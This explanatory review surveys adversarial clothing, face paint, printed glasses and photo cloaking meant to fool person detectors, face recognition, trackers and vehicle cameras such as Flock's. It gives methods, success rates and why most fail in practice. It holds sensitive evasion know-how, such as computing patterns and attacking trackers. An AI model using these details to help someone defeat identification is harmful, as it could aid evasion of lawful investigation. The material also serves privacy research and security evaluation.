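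Distance and camera height also affected the disguise in these simulations. AdvTiles hid the person in 95.9% of pictures from 3 metres and 60.8% from 9 metres. With the camera 30 degrees above the person, it worked in 88.9% of pictures, while AdvCaT's success rate fell from 47.0% at 5 degrees to 15.1% at 30 degrees. But at 9 metres, even random camouflage hid the person in 32.2% of pictures, so part of AdvTiles' success at that distance comes from the detector's weakness.

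A disguise can also imitate a picture that someone might plausibly wear on a shirt. Earlier researchers used image-generating networks for this, but Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, found that such networks restricted the patch's design too much. Requiring a generated patch to survive noise, rotation and creases weakened the attack, raising the detector's AP from 23.4% to 29.8%. Loosening the limits on the network strengthened the attack but made the patches look unrealistic. Guesmi and colleagues instead altered the patch's pixels directly and added a penalty for straying from a chosen picture. They simulated each crease by choosing a random point and direction and shifting nearby pixels that way.

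They aimed partly at small detectors that run inside smart cameras. On film, the patch succeeded 65% of the time against one of these, YOLOv3-tiny. Small models seem easier to fool. When Guesmi and colleagues computed a separate patch for each detector, average precision fell to 6.5% on YOLOv3-tiny, compared with 32.6% on the full-sized YOLOv3, and to 17.0% on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with 24.7% on the full-sized YOLOv4.

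### Unfamiliar detectors and longer videos

Someone passing a camera has to rely on a pattern computed on one detector also fooling another, and success rates vary widely. The AdvCaT pattern computed on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92.2% of digital tests on Mask R-CNN, but in 65.1% on Deformable DETR, which has a quite different design, and 23.3% on YOLOv3. An AdvTiles pattern computed on YOLOv8 had success rates of 97.2% on FCOS, 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, a detector from 2026.

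*VFACamou* (2026) compares several clothing textures on eight detectors. Its own texture succeeded 93.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 95.6% on both Mask R-CNN and FCOS, but only 66.1% on YOLOv8, 56.3% on YOLOv9 and 40.3% on YOLOv3. The four older methods in the comparison did much worse, with none exceeding 18% on YOLOv3. Still, a person who relied on the 95.6% figure could easily encounter a detector like YOLOv3, on which the new texture failed more often than it worked.

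Success rates for single frames are also a poor guide to whether a person gets past a camera. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the detector misses the wearer in 57% of them, as with Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, the detector still finds the wearer about 13 times a second. An alarm that needs only one detection would go off almost at once, but one that needs ten in a row might not, depending on how the misses cluster. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, can also bridge short gaps. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) addresses this problem with clothing designed to hide the wearer over a whole sequence of frames.

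### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so a printed pattern barely affects it if the ink and the plain cloth are the same temperature. To fool a thermal detector, the wearer has to change the pattern of warm and cool areas. Zhu and colleagues did this with small light bulbs in 2021, and in 2022 they presented clothing meant to hide people from thermal detectors at many angles.

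Some systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one. A disguise then has to work in both pictures, because a person hidden in one may be obvious in the other. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues described clothes that keep the visible and thermal patterns on separate areas, so that neither covers the other, but each pattern gets only part of the garment. Long, Jiang and colleagues' *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* describes clothing in which heat activates a disguise intended for both kinds of camera.

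### Vehicles

Cars are easier to disguise than people in one respect, because they don't bend. A texture that works on a 3D model of a car should look nearly the same on the real car, whereas a clothed person differs much more from the model. Researchers can therefore compute the texture in a simulated scene, much as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle.

Some simulators don't let the attacker compute gradients. The attacker can instead train a *clone network* to imitate the simulator and the detector together, and compute gradients through that. Zhang and colleagues published a vehicle camouflage called CAMOU in 2019. In 2022 Wang and colleagues presented one that covers the whole vehicle, because a pattern on one door doesn't help when the camera sees the car from the other side. Hu and colleagues covered whole garments for the same reason.

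### From the computer to the street

Most disguises work less well when people wear them in front of a real camera. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which computed patches for clothing while allowing for wrinkles, angles and the curve of the body, reports up to 100% success on people standing still but 77% on moving people. The table compares its results with the others. Percentages are attack success rates unless marked AP.

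| Disguise | Detector | Digital result | Physical result | People, distances and angles on film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, patch on cardboard | YOLOv2 | 73.5% | no rate given | a person holding the patch |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% | two or three people per video, one in the shirt; best within 4 m and 20° |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% | as above |
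| Wu and colleagues, sweatshirt | YOLOv2 | AP 10.7% | about 50% | one person; two distances; front and back |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | 86.6% | up to 100% still, 77% moving | people standing still and moving |
| AdvTexture | YOLOv2 | AP 36.2% | 74.3%; AP 35.9% | three people; 2 m; full circle |
| AdvCaT | Faster R-CNN | 99.4% | 85.9% | three people; above 61.5% within 4 m; many angles |
| DAP | YOLOv3-tiny | 93.5% | 65% | smart cameras running the detector |
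| AdvTiles | YOLOv5 (digital test) | 97.5% | above 90% at most angles | indoors and outdoors; full circle |

Wu and colleagues used "paper dolls" to look for the cause of the drop. They printed photographs of people, laid printed patches on top and photographed the result. The dolls were flat and faced the camera, so if folds and awkward angles were the main problem, the patches should have worked nearly as well as in the digital tests. The patches worked only slightly better than full-sized posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera's limited resolution, image processing and compression.

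Patterns lose more of their effectiveness on real clothes. AdvCaT's drop to 19.3% without simulated warping shows how much folds can matter, and Xu and colleagues' success rate on YOLOv2 was 64% indoors but 47% outdoors, where the light varied more. Digital tests also tend to overstate how well patches work because they paste them squarely onto the middle of the body. AdvTexture's AP results show no such loss, but its digital test used single pieces of the pattern and its physical test used whole garments, so the extra coverage may have offset any effectiveness lost on camera.

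### Why the figures are hard to compare

The same disguise can score very differently in different papers. Thys and colleagues' patch hid 73.5% of people from YOLOv2 in their digital test. When Xu and colleagues retrained it on their videos, it succeeded in 24% of digital frames. Wang and colleagues measured a 12.6% success rate for the patch on YOLOv5, about the same as for random camouflage. AdvTexture succeeded 93.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN in its inventors' filmed test, but 12.1% of the time in *VFACamou*'s comparison. Researchers adapt their own method to their test scenes but usually test rival patterns unchanged, so these comparisons probably favour the newest method.

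Some of the differences come from the choice of confidence threshold, because a higher threshold makes any disguise look better. Thys and colleagues counted boxes with a confidence above 0.4, Xu and colleagues used 0.7, and the AdvTexture paper averaged over nine thresholds.

The required overlap between boxes can matter even more. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box 250 pixels square around him. The overlap is only 0.32, so under the usual limit of 0.5 the attack counts as a success, although the system has plainly noticed someone. Hu and colleagues tested AdvTexture and AdvCaT on Faster R-CNN with several limits:

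| Overlap needed to count as detected | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the two seem equally good. At 0.01, where almost any box touching the person counts as a detection, AdvTexture hardly ever hides anyone. Hu and colleagues used 0.1 for their other results, because 0.01 can also count stray boxes that have little to do with the person.

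Studies calculate "success rate" in different ways. Guesmi and colleagues calculated their digital rate by subtracting average precision (AP) from 100%, so an AP of 6.5% became a success rate of 93.5%. That isn't the share of people the detector missed, so it can't be compared directly with their 65% on film if the filmed test counted missed detections.

Success rates also don't count the false boxes a disguise creates. A false box next to the wearer may still set off the alarm. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, an earlier patch called AdvReal hid 72.5% of people from YOLOv5, but only 24.3% of the boxes the detector drew were correct. That works out to about 86 false "person" boxes for every 100 people, compared with about 8 for AdvTiles.

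## Can a face be hidden from face recognition?

Clothing that defeats a person detector usually leaves the face bare, so face-recognition software may still identify the wearer. A person can try to stop the software from finding the face, stop it from matching the face to their own photograph (*dodging*), or make it match the face to someone else (*impersonation*).

### An example with two people

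Real embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent faces, have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how these aims differ. Suppose a database holds a photograph of Anna with the embedding (2, 1) and one of Ben with the embedding (5, 5). The software reports a match at any distance below 1.2. A camera then photographs Anna five times:

| Anna's appearance | New embedding | Distance to Anna's photo | Distance to Ben's photo | Result |
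|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | 4.5 | match with Anna |
| Weak disguise | (2.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | 4.0 | match with Anna |
| Stronger disguise | (3.2, 2.6) | 2.0 | 3.0 | no match |
| Disguise computed to imitate Ben | (4.7, 4.6) | 4.5 | 0.5 | match with Ben |
| Make-up that defeats the face finder | none | none | none | no comparison |

With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the weak disguise would work too. But many systems return a list of the nearest photographs instead of a yes or no. Even the stronger disguise fails against these, because Anna's own photograph is still nearer than Ben's. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) note that police departments often compile a list of suspects, so the paper also reports how often the right person is among the 50 nearest photographs. To drop off such a list, Anna would need 50 other photographs to be nearer to her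 new picture than her own photograph is.

### Keeping software from finding the face

In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up patterns meant to stop software from finding a face. He aimed them at the Viola-Jones detector, which Sharif and colleagues still described in 2016 as by far the most widely used face detector. According to them, Harvey based his designs on how the detector behaved, and the results were conspicuous.

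The Viola-Jones detector examines many small windows of the picture and puts each through a series of tests, from simple to complex. Each test combines a few brightness comparisons, such as whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it, and checks the total against a threshold. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails one test. This makes the detector fast, but a disguise only has to make the face fail one test. Hair across the bridge of the nose or dark paint on a cheek can disrupt these contrasts.

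Sharif and colleagues computed changes to 20 photographs of faces so that they would fail the first test. This hid 19 of the faces, though some of the changes were easy to see. After adding accessories such as a wig, glasses and a winter hat to the pictures, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes. They altered only image files, and nobody wore the result in front of a camera.

Newer face detectors are mostly neural networks trained on large numbers of faces, including turned and partly covered ones. They don't rely on a short series of contrast tests that a hairstyle can disrupt, so CV Dazzle's success against Viola-Jones is little evidence that it would work on them. An attacker can still compute a pattern designed to fool them, as with any other neural network.

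Yamada and colleagues tried glasses that emit near-infrared light. People can't see this light, but many camera sensors record it, so it adds noise to the image around the eyes. Sharif and colleagues describe the glasses as effective against face detection software but very noticeable. A camera with an infrared filter would block most of the light.

Harvey's later HyperFace project tried to draw face finders away from the wearer's face with fabric printed with dozens of shapes they can mistake for faces. But like other detectors, a face finder removes duplicate boxes only where they overlap, so a false face on a scarf doesn't remove the box around the wearer's head. If the scarf produces 40 false faces, the software computes 41 embeddings, and one of them still matches the wearer. The print could help against software that keeps only a few faces from each picture, or it could annoy an operator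 with false alarms.

### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether printed eyeglass frames could fool face recognition itself. Three of the researchers wore the frames to test two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. The team had full access to both networks and computed a separate design for each wearer and each aim. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence passed a threshold chosen to limit false matches.

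| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier because any wrong name counted as success. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom, and Sharif and colleagues suggest that some people are particularly hard for others to imitate. Wearer C could not fool the smaller network until he wore larger frames. He was the only one of the three with glasses in his training photographs, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with him.

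The conditions favoured the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. Both networks also chose from a fixed list of names, whereas a surveillance system usually compares a face's embedding with those in a much larger database.

The team also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose parameters they didn't have. They trained it to recognize ten people, then drew glasses onto photographs and adjusted the glasses after each answer from the service. All four impersonations they tried worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on who was impersonating whom. They never printed these glasses. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a network to generate the frames.

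### A sticker on a hat

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) used a rectangular paper sticker on a hat to attack ArcFace, then one of the best public face-recognition models. ArcFace compares embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two faces therefore match when their similarity is above the threshold.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat pulled down to the eyes, with a sticker computed and printed for that person. Most stickers lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photograph by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without a sticker. The two smallest reductions were for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Many of the stickers looked like raised eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows are important for recognizing faces.

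Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it depends on the threshold the operator sets. For ArcFace they quote thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, with higher values allowing fewer false matches. Nine of the ten wearers' scores fell below 0.2, so they would have escaped a match even at the lowest threshold. In almost every case, at least one of 1,000 strangers scored higher than the wearer's own photograph. The wearer would therefore not top a list of matches, but could still appear in the first 50.

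These results come from one photograph per person, taken in the same conditions as the photographs used to compute the sticker. Four of the ten people also posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. The stickers still worked, but less well, especially when a wearer leaned back and less of the sticker was visible. They were also weaker against other face-recognition models. *FACESEC*, which tested five face-recognition systems, found that an attacker without access to the target system gains more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data.

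### Make-up and face paint

In early research on make-up, Feng and Prabhakaran divided the face into seven parts and covered or painted those that differed most from the average face. Sharif and colleagues point out that the pair tested this on old recognition methods. More recent attacks use gradients to compute the make-up. One, ImU, uses lipstick to impersonate another person, but it needs photographs of both people and a new calculation for each user.

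Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked instead for a single design that anyone could paint on. They limited it to stripes or chevrons and used gradients to adjust the colours, width and angle. They then painted three patterns on 20 people in turn: a random one, the best computed one, and one restricted to a set of permitted colours. With the unpainted faces, this gave 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Ten models had to recognize photographs of the same person as a match. The table shows how often five of them succeeded:

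| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern was clearly more effective than random paint, but most models still recognized most of the painted faces. TransFace recognized nine in ten, even though Borsukiewicz and colleagues had computed the pattern on that model. The pattern restricted to permitted colours did almost as well as the best one, with an average of 82.8%.

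The effect had been much larger in a simulation. When GPT-5.2 added the best pattern to 92 photographs from a public collection, average accuracy fell to 26.2%. Part of the difference probably comes from the photographs rather than the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all their pictures of each person on one day, in good and even light, which makes matching easier than with ordinary pictures, so a street camera might be less accurate.

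Several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because phones use a strict threshold, and that the paint might therefore also work against searches of very large databases, which need strict thresholds to avoid false matches. This is plausible for automatic alarms, but less so when an investigator looks through a list of the closest matches. The researchers accept that covering the face, where the law allows it, is usually simpler and hides it better. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

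### Altering the photographs in the database

All these disguises change the new picture. A person can also try to spoil the stored pictures by altering photographs before posting them online, in case a company such as Clearview AI collects them. Researchers call this alteration a *cloak*. If Anna posts only cloaked photographs with embeddings near (5, 5), the database will link her name to that region. When a street camera later records her real face at (2.3, 1.4), the distance to her cloaked photographs is about 4.5, which is too large for the software to find a match.

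*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) altered each of a user's photographs to move its embedding towards that of a stranger whose embedding was very different from the user's. The method kept visible distortion within a set limit. In the researchers' own tests, models trained on the altered photographs failed to recognize new pictures of the user more than 95% of the time.

They also tried three commercial services with photographs of one team member, uploading 50 cloaked pictures and testing recognition on 32 uncloaked ones. Their basic cloaks prevented recognition every time on Microsoft Azure, 34% of the time on Amazon Rekognition and never on Face++. Cloaks computed on adversarially trained models worked every time on all three.

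Cherepanova and colleagues criticized this test as too small and built their own tool, LowKey. It pushes a photograph's embedding as far as possible from the original, in no particular direction. In outline, it maximizes

[average over four models of D(x, x′) + D(x, blur(x′))] − α·V(x, x′)

where x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, D the distance between their embeddings, V the visible difference, and α the weight given to it. The blurred copy makes the alteration rely on broad changes instead of fine grain.

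To test Amazon's service, the researchers protected the stored photographs of 100 people and mixed them with photographs of 430 other people and a million pictures of strangers. They left the strangers out of the Microsoft test because that service needed a name for every picture. The table shows the share of new, unaltered pictures that each service matched to the right person.

| Stored photographs | Amazon, nearest match | Amazon, among the 50 nearest | Microsoft, nearest match |
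|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The results for Fawkes contradict the perfect score its inventors reported. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the tiny original test and the assumption that a company trains its model on each person's photographs. Large systems normally use a ready-made model and compare embeddings instead.

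Later tools try to make the alterations look natural. *DiffProtect* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to alter features of the face instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) moves the face's embedding towards another person's while a diffusion model generates the picture, and penalizes changes to the facial structure.

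### Why the protection doesn't last

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no cloak can protect people reliably. The user chooses a cloak once, before posting the picture, but the company keeps a copy and can process it years later with any model it likes. The cloak therefore has to fool every model the company might use in the future.

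Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument with photographs of 530 celebrities, treating 20 of them, one at a time, as the protected user. Against an ordinary model, Fawkes and LowKey raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran both public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the model to treat a person's cloaked and uncloaked pictures alike. After that, it recognized protected users about as well as everyone else. They also trained a detector that identified cloaked photographs almost perfectly, so a cloak could draw attention to someone who wants privacy.

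A company can defeat the cloaks without knowing about them by waiting for a better model. The original Fawkes substantially affected only the model it targeted. An April 2021 update worked on several others but failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained on faces.

Someone could design a new cloak to fool CLIP, but it would not help with photographs that a company had already copied. In one test, the updated Fawkes cloak fooled a model every time when all of a user's photographs had it, but the model's error rate was only 6% when half of them had the original cloak instead.

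These experiments had limits. The team made its own face-recognition version of CLIP and knew of no deployed system like it. This version was slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best models, though running it alongside MagFace solved that problem. The experiments also used well-prepared celebrity photographs and only one protected user at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But they counted only the nearest match, which makes the cloaks look more effective. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these details, and it also applies to newer tools such as DiffProtect.

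Shan and colleagues had already conceded that Fawkes was not future-proof and would not stop someone determined to track a particular person. They expected cloaks to improve along with recognition, but better cloaks can't protect photographs that have already been copied. A supporter of Fawkes quoted in UChicago CS News argues that companies will exploit loopholes in any regulation, and that such tools give people some power in the meantime. This is a reason to try the tools, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. *Oriole* (2021), another paper directed against Fawkes, warns that Fawkes may also be vulnerable to an opponent with full access to the model.

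Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think that disguises worn in front of the camera are in a better position, because the operator has to choose a model first and the wearer can adapt to it. That holds for a system that checks faces as people walk past, but an operator who keeps the recording can run a later model on it, and the wearer can no longer change the disguise.

### If ordinary photographs are already in the database

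Cloaking new photographs does very little for someone whose uncloaked pictures are already in the database. Suppose the database holds Anna's old picture at (2, 1) and a hundred cloaked ones near (5, 5). A new picture of her at (2.3, 1.4) is only 0.5 from the old one, so the software reports a match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph was enough to defeat the existing cloaking tools.

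Shan and colleagues suggest posting many more cloaked photographs to outweigh the ordinary ones. This can confuse a model trained on all of a person's pictures, but protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the pictures were uncloaked. Creating a second account under another name, with pictures altered to have embeddings similar to those of the user's real face, worked better. Protection then stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own pictures were uncloaked. But the test assumed the user knew which model the company used.

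A company can also avoid cloaks by using only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. These remain useful for years because software can reliably recognize a 30-year-old from pictures taken at 20. Some databases also contain passport photographs, which people can't cloak.

The remaining technical option is to change how the face looks to the camera, which had modest results when Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured it. For people with few photographs online, posting no more of them is better than relying on a cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cloaking tools will persuade such people to publish pictures they would otherwise keep private.

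## Do these disguises work against surveillance systems in use?

There is little evidence that these disguises work against surveillance systems in use. Researchers have mostly tested them on detectors running on their own computers, and the best-known demonstrations of 2026 came from people who designed the disguises or were raising money to sell them. Surveillance systems also have more ways to notice someone than a detector processing a single frame. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that such systems typically combine detection with tracking and identification, and often use thermal cameras at night.

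### One frame and a hundred frames

Suppose a disguise hides a person in 95% of frames, and the person is in view for 100 frames, or about three seconds of ordinary video. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, the chance of being missed in all 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If every frame gave the same result as the first, the chance would be 95%.

The true figure lies between the two. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the detector tends to miss the wearer in many frames in a row, but a run can end when the wearer turns, steps into shadow or folds the pattern with an arm. We can roughly allow for this by dividing the 100 frames into groups, with the disguise either working or failing throughout each group. The table shows the chance that the detector misses the wearer in all 100 frames, for disguises that work in 95%, 80% and 57% of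 frames. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt reached 57% on film.

| Independent groups in 100 frames | 95% per frame | 80% per frame | 57% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 57% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Papers that report only a success rate per frame don't show which row of the table applies. More cameras make evasion harder. Someone with a 60% chance of getting past each of five cameras has about an 8% chance of getting past all of them, if the results are independent.

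### Tracking

In the table, a single detection counts as finding the wearer, but many systems pass the detector's boxes to a *tracker*, which links them into a path for each person. A tracker predicts where each person will appear in the next frame and matches the new boxes to those predictions. It usually starts a track only after several detections in a row, so it doesn't follow every false box. It also keeps a track for a while after the detections stop, in case the person has only walked behind a pillar.

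The rule for starting tracks can help the wearer. If the tracker needs three detections in a row and the disguise fails in a random 5% of frames, a track has only about a 1% chance of starting within 100 frames. But failures are seldom random. Someone who turns sideways for half a second may be detected in 15 frames in a row, which is enough to start a track.

Once a system is tracking a person or object, a disguise has to prevent detection for long enough that the tracker ends the track. If the tracker does so after 30 missed frames in a row, a disguise that works in 95% of frames, each independent of the others, has only a 21% chance of working through any particular 30. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a study of driving videos, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that an attack aimed only at the detector had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect the tracking, and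 that no existing attack was that reliable.

Jia and colleagues then attacked the tracker itself. In a few frames, their method replaces the true box with a slightly displaced one. The tracker registers the displacement as movement and predicts the next position in the wrong direction. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker may no longer connect it with the old track. The attack succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only suppressed detections. However, they changed the video files digitally, and a printed shirt can't produce a particular false box in three chosen frames.

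A successful attack on the tracker can make a surveillance system give one person two identities, or continue one person's track on somebody else. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that such lasting errors can matter more than a few missed detections, so researchers should measure how long a system keeps the right identity. A wearer whose track breaks is still visible to the detector, but benefits because the system can no longer link where they were earlier to where they are now.

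### Heat, stored video and human viewers

A printed pattern designed to fool ordinary cameras has little effect on thermal ones, so tests with ordinary cameras are poor evidence of how well it would work at a site that uses both, especially at night.

A system that covers several cameras also has to recognize the same person in each of them. When it can't see the face, it can compare clothing and build, so a loud pattern makes the wearer easier to follow once any camera has detected them. Investigators can also search for clothing. Flock Safety, a US company that sells number-plate cameras to police, runs a network that they can search. Police had used it at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars, with descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", according to data reviewed by the news site 404 Media and described in Bruce Schneier's *On Flock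 License Plate Tracking Cameras*. An unusual shirt would make the wearer easier to find in such a search, provided the software had detected them.

The disguise has no effect on a person watching the screen. Bill Swearingen, who designed one of the patterns discussed below, told Wilmore (2026) in *No Recognition*, "You're still on video; you're still recorded." He wants to prevent software from adding a name and a time. This helps someone worried about automatic logs of everyone at a protest, because no police force has enough staff to watch all its recordings. It helps much less if investigators already know the place and time and can watch the recording themselves.

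### Street scenes, different cameras and commercial products

REAP, a benchmark that Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests how well adversarial patches work outside the conditions they were designed for. It digitally adds patches to more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. The patches appeared to be less of a threat than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success in these photographs. Digital tests of clothing may be unreliable for the same reason, since most of those described earlier paste a pattern onto a person in a simpler way than REAP does.

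The camera also affects whether a patch works, because different makes process their pictures differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* that earlier attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce because they ignored this processing. They trained a network to imitate it, and adjusted the patch to hide the person while adjusting the simulated camera's settings to make the person visible again. The resulting patch hid people in pictures taken with two cameras and four phones. This makes an unknown camera less of an obstacle, but the wearer still doesn't know which detector and tracker are in use.

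The closest thing to a controlled test of products was done on cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial vehicles. One kind of attack could succeed 100% of the time against a particular function of one system. But the attacks did not generalize, and overall success was much lower than the researchers had expected from the original papers.

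One likely reason they identified is that many commercial systems store a sign's position. Once such a system has recognized a stop sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed that position, even if the detector loses the sign. An attack meant to hide the sign therefore has to work during the whole approach. A patterned shirt has to work just as consistently against a tracker that maintains a person's track through missed detections. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues suggested is easier to defeat, because an attack can succeed overall while failing in almost half of the frames.

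The study shows that attacks can work on finished products, and that a high success rate on a research model is weak evidence that an attack will work on them. Its results don't provide a success rate for surveillance cameras, because road signs are flat and rigid, cars approach them from a narrow range of directions, and the cars' software performs a different task.

### Weckert's shirt and the cameras at Kottbusser Tor

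In August 2026 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert attracted wide attention with a patterned shirt called Digital Camouflage. He made it in response to a pilot project at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin square and underground station where police have installed cameras with software that analyses people's behaviour. 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes them as the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. Weckert (2026) writes in *Digital Camouflage* that the software sorts behaviour into normal and suspicious, that three more sites will follow, and that the manufacturer's name is secret.

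Weckert computed the pattern with the open-source software that Hu and colleagues had published for AdvTexture. He says he showed a design to the detector, measured its confidence that it was seeing a person, adjusted the design and repeated these steps until the confidence fell sharply. He used YOLO detectors both to develop the shirt and to test it.

A reporter from 404 Media tested the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box round him with the label "person". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away. He repeated the test, and the box disappeared again.

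An outsider therefore confirmed the effect, but in Weckert's own set-up and on a detector Weckert had chosen. In the reporter's account, he held the shirt flat in front of him rather than wearing it. The account includes no comparison with an ordinary shirt held the same way, which matters because covering part of the body already weakens detection, as Wu and colleagues found with a plain grey rectangle. Weckert's website also has a demonstration in which the software marks every passer-by except the wearer, and photographs and video from Kottbusser Tor itself. Several other pictures on the site are labelled as AI-generated, so they are not evidence that the shirt works.

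Simon Weckert writes that the effect of his Digital Camouflage shirt depends on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that the shirt doesn't promise anonymity. He makes no claim about any government system. Some press reports went further. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* opens by describing a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems", and PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline.

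He argues that outsiders can't check whether the Berlin cameras would miss the wearer, and that cities shouldn't install systems that nobody can test independently. The secrecy does prevent a proper test, but it is also a reason not to rely on the shirt. Software that looks for fights or people lying on the ground may analyse the positions of heads, arms and legs as well as drawing boxes round people. A pattern trained to defeat YOLO's boxes could easily fail against that kind of analysis, as some commercial clothes did in a test described below.

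### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

The demonstration closest to a real surveillance product took place on 7 August 2026 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist from Kansas City, had spent about a year developing patterns in a project called noRecognition. With help from Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of them and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot. In *An "invisible" car?*, Cluley (2026) wrote that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. He added that the wheels had caused difficulties and that the wrap left the number plate uncovered.

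An uncovered plate might not matter, because the attack was aimed at the software's ability to detect the vehicle. According to Centrum.cz's Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, Flock's software records a vehicle's make, model, colour, type and distinguishing marks as well as its plate, but it first has to find a vehicle in the picture. If it doesn't draw a box around one, it creates no entry that police can search for later or connect with other sightings.

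The evidence did not change for about a month. Nobody had published the camera's logs or an independent audit. Donut Media, which had the film of the drive, was not an outside examiner because it had helped prepare the car.

A Donut Media video, as described by Carscoops (2026), showed mixed results. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera takes and saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that level. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The coverage does not make clear whether this was the DEF CON drive or a separate test.

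The unwrapped car was a useful control, but the test also needed a run with plain film over the same windows and bodywork. Flock's software apparently relies on several features of a car, including its wheels and heat, and covering the windows removes one of the most recognizable. Without that second control, nobody can tell how much the pattern contributed. Carscoops calls the result "wildly impractical" and points out that any human witness could pick out the car at once.

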